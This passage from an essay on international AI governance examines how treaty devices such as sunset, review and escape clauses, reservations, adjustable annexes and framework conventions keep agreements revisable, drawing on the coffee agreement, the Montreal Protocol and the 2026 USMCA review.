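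A government cannot recall a model once people around the world have copied its weights, so too little restraint can become permanent even without a treaty. Excessive restrictions can at least be undone, although the parties may take years to agree and some people will not live to see the delayed benefits. Doing too little early on may also lead to harsher controls later. If dangerous models were already circulating, a government might have to monitor ordinary computers as well as large data centres, and Scher and colleagues are not sure that this would be possible.

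## Clauses that keep an agreement revisable

A treaty that restrains AI too much or too little does less harm if its parties can correct it. Negotiators have several standard ways to make correction possible, and governments use them more often than people tend to assume. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos, 2020) describes a random sample of agreements registered with the United Nations, in which the typical agreement lasts for a fixed term. More than 80% of the economic agreements and just over half of the environmental ones have an end date.

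| Device | How it works | Who can trigger it | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The agreement ends on a set date unless the parties renew it | Any party whose consent renewal requires | A useful rule lapses, or the parties renew a bad one out of habit |
| Review clause | The parties must re-examine the agreement at set times | Nobody needs to, because the date is fixed | The parties change nothing, or the strongest one demands concessions |
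| Escape clause | A party suspends an obligation for a while and stays in the agreement | One party, if it meets the conditions | Governments use it constantly if it is cheap and ignore it if it is expensive |
| Reservation | A state joins without accepting part of the treaty | One state, normally only when it joins | It cannot deal with problems that appear later |
| Framework convention | The parties agree on general duties first and detailed protocols later | The parties together, though each decides whether to join a protocol | Protocols come late, or important states stay out |
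| Adjustable annex | The parties change technical limits without ratifying a new treaty | A meeting of the parties, sometimes by majority vote | It covers only what is already on the list |

### Fixed terms

The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 shows why governments might prefer an agreement that expires. It set export quotas to raise and stabilize coffee prices. Brazil and Colombia wanted to keep their large shares, while many African countries were expanding production and wanted room to grow. According to Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, these countries could never have agreed on permanent quotas, but they could accept temporary ones because they knew they would renegotiate. The quotas changed in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8%.

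Koremenos argues that a limited term can make a promise more credible. A country that expects its position to improve has a reason to keep an unfavourable bargain for a few years, but would probably break or leave a permanent one. A limited term is different from an easy exit, because the parties must still comply fully until the term ends. On this view, how long countries keep cooperating matters more than how long any single agreement lasts.

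The evidence comes from 234 agreements, mostly concluded between 1970 and 1999. One group of researchers recorded the problems governments faced and another recorded the clauses they chose, so that neither judgement would influence the other. About 60% of the agreements involved high uncertainty about the future, and these were more likely to have an end date. Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, also predicts that governments use fixed terms more when they dislike risk and less when the terms are costly, and reports that the data support this. *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* replies that existing laws and institutions also affect how long states make their agreements last.

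These results are good evidence that governments choose the length of agreements with some care. They are weaker evidence that fixed terms work, because nobody can observe how the same agreement would have fared without a fixed term.

The coffee case also shows how a sunset clause can go wrong. Koremenos counts the end of the quotas as a success because prices had stabilised, Latin American economies had diversified and the United States had won the Cold War. That seems generous. Members could not agree on new quotas, so the system collapsed in July 1989, months before the Berlin Wall fell, and coffee prices then dropped steeply.

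A fixed term is useful only if the parties learn something before it ends. In a coffee agreement, for example, prices depend on the weather as well as on quotas, so the parties might learn little from two or three years of prices about whether the quotas were fair. Serious AI accidents are rare, so a two-year agreement on reporting them could similarly expire before it had produced any useful reports. An end date also does less than it appears to in an investment treaty with a survival clause, which keeps existing investments protected after the treaty ends.

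### What an escape should cost

Some surprises need a response before an agreement comes up for renewal. An *escape clause* lets a party temporarily suspend an obligation without breaking or leaving the agreement. In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, Rosendorff and Milner (2001) asked why governments would weaken their own promises this way.

In their model, two countries first bargain over the penalty for using the clause, then trade over many periods. In each period an unexpected event, such as a fall in prices, can put a government under strong pressure to protect its own companies. The government can pay the penalty, raise its tariffs for that period and return to the agreement with its reputation intact. The other country tolerates this because it may need to do the same later.

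The penalty for using an escape clause must be high enough to deter routine use but low enough that a government won't leave the agreement to avoid it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that breaking a promise is worth 1 to a government in an ordinary year and 12 in an emergency, and that the government would lose 8 by leaving. If the penalty is less than 1, the government will use the clause every year and the promise will mean nothing. If it is more than 8, the government will leave in an emergency. With a penalty between 1 and 8, the government will keep its promise in ordinary years and use the clause in an emergency while staying in the agreement. A government that would lose 30 by leaving would still accept a penalty of 11 in an emergency, so two parties to the same agreement could want very different penalties.

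Rosendorff and Milner add that escape clauses make agreements easier to reach. Governments bargain hardest over terms they expect to be stuck with, and an escape clause makes the initial terms matter less.

Rosendorff and Milner also expected sunset clauses to be rarer than escape clauses because renegotiation is burdensome. But in Koremenos's sample, most agreements have an end date and only 19% have an escape clause. The economic agreements in that sample, though, cover commodities, finance, investment and money, while Rosendorff and Milner were writing about trade agreements, nearly all of which have some kind of escape clause.

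Experience under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade only partly fits the theory. Governments used its main escape clause 150 times between 1950 and 1994. A government that did so was supposed to compensate its trading partners or face retaliation, but *Flexibility in International Agreements* reports that both became trivial over time. Governments were instead restrained by the need to prove that they met the clause's conditions, since other members could challenge them. Other members did so when the United States put emergency tariffs on steel in 2002.

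Governments also found easier ways out. A country that accuses foreign companies of dumping, meaning selling at unfairly low prices, can raise duties on their goods without compensating anyone. In an AI agreement, the easier way out would probably be the national security exception, especially where each government decides for itself whether the exception applies, as under USMCA. If negotiators make the escape clause too burdensome, governments may start calling their AI rules security measures instead.

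Human rights treaties rely on publicity instead of payment, so a government that suspends rights in an emergency has to notify the other parties. *Flexibility in International Agreements* describes two studies of these emergency clauses. Stable democracies with strong courts were the most likely to use the clauses properly, and they usually explained which rights they were suspending and for how long. Autocracies, unlike democracies, violated more rights during declared emergencies. The duty to explain therefore seems least effective in autocracies, where people need it most, which is a reason not to rely on publicity alone in an AI treaty that includes them.

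An escape clause would be useful after a sudden AI accident. A government could demand the source code of every similar system for six months, as long as it published its reasons and paid for secure inspection. The clause would work poorly for a discovery with lasting consequences, such as proof that safety tests always require access to code, because a temporary exception makes sense only if the old rule will eventually be suitable again.

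### Reservations

A *reservation* is a statement by a state, when it signs or joins a treaty, that excludes or changes the effect of certain provisions for that state. In Koremenos's sample, 32% of human rights agreements had reservations when they took effect, compared with 1% of economic agreements. The difference makes sense because a trade agreement is an exchange, so a country that exempts itself from one clause takes something from its partners.

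Reservations do little about premature commitment, because a state has to predict which promise it will regret before new evidence arrives. Bolivia got around this by leaving the drug convention and rejoining with a reservation, a move few trade partners would accept. But a state that is unsure about one article of an AI treaty could exclude that article when it joins and withdraw the reservation once it knows more.

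### How the ozone agreements kept up with the science

The ozone agreements are the best example of rules that governments revised quickly as they learned more. In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet radiation. Governments disagreed for years about how serious the danger was. In March 1985 they adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which committed them to research and "appropriate measures" but did not limit any gas. Two months later, British scientists reported a large loss of ozone over Antarctica.

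Governments signed the first real limits on CFCs, the Montreal Protocol, on September 16, 1987. The original text, reproduced in *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2018), required countries to freeze their use of CFCs and later cut it to 50% of the 1986 level. These limits were much too weak. If tightening them had required a new treaty each time, every parliament would have had to approve every change, and countries that did not ratify would have kept the old limits.

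The protocol avoids this with a procedure called *adjustment*, set out in Article 2(9) of the current text, *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987). Experts first assess the latest science and technology. The secretariat then sends any proposed change to the parties at least six months before they meet. The parties must try to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the change, provided they include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the UN notifies the parties.

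An adjustment can be as small as replacing three words. In 1995 the parties to the Montreal Protocol lowered the cap on HCFCs, a group of less harmful substitutes for CFCs. The decision, in UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*, replaces "Three point one" with "Two point eight". The parties adopted it on December 7, and it applied to all of them from August 5, 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996).

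Other adjustments were much larger. In 1990 the parties replaced the 50% cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for industrialised countries forward to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010. In all, the parties adjusted the limits at seven meetings between 1990 and 2018.

The procedure works only for substances already on the protocol's lists. Adding a new one requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The parties have amended the protocol five times, most recently in 2016 to add HFCs, which warm the climate but do not harm the ozone layer.

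The United Nations (2018) expected the ozone layer to recover by around the middle of this century. The International Science Council cites modelling in which the Montreal Protocol prevents about 2 million cases of skin cancer a year by 2030.

Good drafting explains only part of this success. According to Falkner (2005), chemical companies such as DuPont and ICI first opposed binding rules, later supported them, and then raced to sell substitutes. Once they had substitutes, stricter limits could increase their profits. The protocol also gave developing countries money and extra time, which made them less likely to block a change. It restricted trade in the listed chemicals with countries outside it, so a country that lost a vote had a good reason to stay. Relatively few companies made CFCs, and governments could measure how much they made.

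Grundmann (2018) notes in *Ozone and climate governance* that several commentators have treated the Montreal Protocol's success as significant for other global environmental problems, above all climate change. That success may be harder to repeat with AI, because AI companies have no harmless substitute to sell in place of their most capable models. They would lose money under a stricter limit, so they would probably lobby against it. But like CFCs, advanced AI chips come from only a few companies, which would make a limit on computing power easier to monitor.

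An AI treaty could put its limit on training compute in an annex that the parties adjust in the same way, but this might still be too slow. A change would take a year, with six months to circulate the proposal and six more before it takes effect. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by almost two-thirds in that time. The parties could shorten both periods, or write a schedule under which the limit falls automatically unless they vote to stop it. A schedule would be faster, but the parties would have to guess future progress when they wrote it.

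Negotiators would also have to decide what the annex could cover. If it listed only training compute, the parties could not use it to limit the compute a model uses while answering questions. A broader annex would solve that problem, but governments might refuse to let a majority impose new kinds of limits on them.

### The case for a framework convention on AI

The ozone agreements have encouraged proposals for a similar two-step design for AI. Villalobos and Maas make the most detailed legal case for one in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*. The parties first agree on a *framework convention*, which states aims, sets broad duties and creates permanent bodies, such as a regular conference and a secretariat. They leave the detailed rules to later agreements, called protocols. The alternative is a separate, detailed treaty for each problem.

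The argument for agreeing only on general duties at first rests partly on option value. Nobody knows how capable AI systems will become or which responses will work. Governments that rushed into a detailed treaty could get it wrong, and multilateral treaties are so hard to amend that the mistake might last for decades. If they started with general duties, they could write the detailed rules when they knew more. In the meantime, any country could adopt stricter rules at home.

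Villalobos and Maas also hope that a framework would keep rivals in one system. Without one, they expect the United States and its allies to agree on the safety of AI models, and a group led by China to agree separately on sharing AI's benefits. A single convention could contain vague duties on both subjects, and each side might accept the whole to get the part it wanted.

They acknowledge that this approach has often been slow:

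| Framework | Later agreement | Time between the dates they took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention on ozone | Montreal Protocol | 4 months |
| UN climate convention | Kyoto Protocol | 11 years |
| UN climate convention | Paris Agreement | 22 years |
| Convention on Biological Diversity | Cartagena Protocol | 10 years |
| Convention on Biological Diversity | Nagoya Protocol | 21 years |

The ozone agreements are an exception in how quickly a protocol followed the framework. Villalobos and Maas cite the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, who argues that governments choose a framework because they cannot agree on the details, so the protocols will be hard to negotiate too. If she is right, the Montreal Protocol came quickly because governments were already close to agreement, and copying the ozone design would not by itself make AI protocols quick to negotiate.

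The first stage could also achieve little. Governments might treat a vague minimum as all they have to do, or ratify the convention and then refuse to join the protocols. Voters might believe the problem is under control. Such delay does the most damage where harm is permanent, and Villalobos and Maas doubt that the world can safely rely on vague AI duties for long.

They therefore recommend a hybrid. The convention would contain detailed duties wherever governments already agree, and an institution would check compliance from the start. It would list the protocols that members had to negotiate, perhaps with deadlines. Members would also get economic benefits, such as access to markets or to advanced AI. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste is a precedent, since it set detailed rules on transport at once and left liability for a later protocol.

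The hybrid answers the objections better than a pure framework would, but each addition has a drawback. A deadline can make governments negotiate, but they may still fail to agree. Economic benefits would attract members, but the prospect of losing them would make it more costly to leave.

The detailed duties are the riskiest part. Villalobos and Maas suggest that governments could already ban highly advanced AI systems capable of "longer-range planning". Companies now sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks, so if governments had adopted such a ban, they might already be arguing about whether it covered ordinary products. A framework is supposed to prevent this kind of early mistake. Villalobos and Maas also point to UN resolutions calling for AI that is "safe, secure, and trustworthy", but governments can support those words and still disagree about what to ban. A duty to report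 serious accidents would be safer for the first stage, because governments would have little reason to regret it.

### The first test of the USMCA review clause

The USMCA trade agreement combines a sunset clause with a review clause. It took effect on July 1, 2020, for a 16-year term. On its sixth anniversary, each government had to confirm whether it wanted a new 16-year term. If all three had agreed, the new term would have run until 2042.

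On July 1, 2026, the United States refused to renew the USMCA (called CUSMA in Canada), citing the agreement's "shortcomings" (Van Dyk, 2026, *U.S. rejects CUSMA renewal, triggers annual review process, cites deal’s ‘shortcomings’*). The refusal did not end the agreement (Brookings, 2026, *USMCA fails to renew*). The three governments must now review it every year and can agree to extend it at any review. If they never do, it will expire in 2036.

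The clause gives each government the same right to refuse, but that right is worth much more to the United States. Canada and Mexico depend far more on the American market than the United States does on theirs, so they have more to fear from expiry. The United States can ask for concessions every year in return for its consent, and it can offer better terms to one partner than to the other. A commentator in coverage accompanying Van Dyk's report said the United States wanted to "play divide and conquer".

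*Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* gives a more general reason to expect this. A state that expects to become more powerful gives up future bargaining power if it accepts an agreement that is hard to leave. A country that expects to lead in AI might therefore prefer short agreements with frequent reviews. Its partners may welcome these as a precaution against uncertainty, but find at the first review that their position is weaker than when they signed.

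The review clause accounts for only part of this pressure. The earlier North American Free Trade Agreement had no end date and no scheduled review of this kind, but the United States still forced a renegotiation in 2017, partly by threatening to leave. It could also leave USMCA on six months' notice. Refusing to extend USMCA is milder than threatening to leave, because the agreement stays in force for ten more years while the governments argue. The clause adds a regular occasion for demands, which even a government that did not want to threaten withdrawal could use.

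Companies bear part of the cost. Suppose a manufacturer needs 12 years to recover the cost of a new factory in Ontario. When USMCA took effect, the company could count on 16 years of the agreement unless a party withdrew. It now has less than ten, and the period shrinks every year until the governments agree to renew. The company might still build if it expects a late renewal, but it would want a higher return. Canadian industries felt "insecure" before the deadline, according to a headline beside Van Dyk's report, but that does not show how much investment Canada has lost. The effect will be hard to measure because American tariffs have also discouraged investment.

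Regulators face the same uncertainty. A Canadian ministry planning a law on AI testing could not know whether the source code clause would be narrower, wider or gone by the time the law took effect.

A narrower review would reduce these problems. If the three governments had scheduled a separate review of the digital trade chapter, and only that chapter could expire, Canada could have argued about source code without putting its car exports at risk. But the United States would have had less reason to accept this design, because it would have lost most of its bargaining power over the digital rules.

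### Choosing a device for each commitment

In the model in *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* (2018), countries cooperate less deeply from the start because one of them might leave, even if none ever does. Blocking every exit is still not optimal in the model, because the best level of cooperation always leaves some chance that a country will leave. Koremenos (2016), in *Flexibility provisions in the design of international law*, argues that states are less likely to break agreements designed for uncertainty. Both can be true, since governments may promise less in a flexible agreement but keep more of what they promise.

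Negotiators also do not need every device. *Flexibility in International Agreements* notes that an agreement with a short term or easy withdrawal has less need for specific exceptions. The best choice depends on what makes a particular commitment hard to change.

| What binds the government | Device that would loosen it | Price of using it |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal terms | A right to leave one chapter, and a short survival clause or none | Partners can also drop the parts they dislike, so they may offer less at the start |
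| Source code clauses | An escape clause for serious accidents, and a separate review of the digital chapter | Companies face a greater risk of leaks, and a stronger partner may use the review to widen the ban |
| Tariff-backed deals | An end date for the digital commitments | The tariff threat may return on that date |
| Investor claims | An annex of protected AI safety rules that the governments can update together | Some investors may go elsewhere, and each update needs the other government's consent |
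| Technical standards | A fixed date for reviewing the edition named in the law | Companies pay to be certified again, and regulators need more technical staff |
| Limits on AI development | An adjustable annex for thresholds, combined with relaxation conditions such as those Finke discusses | A government that loses a vote must obey or leave, and companies may prepare to race if they expect the limit to loosen |
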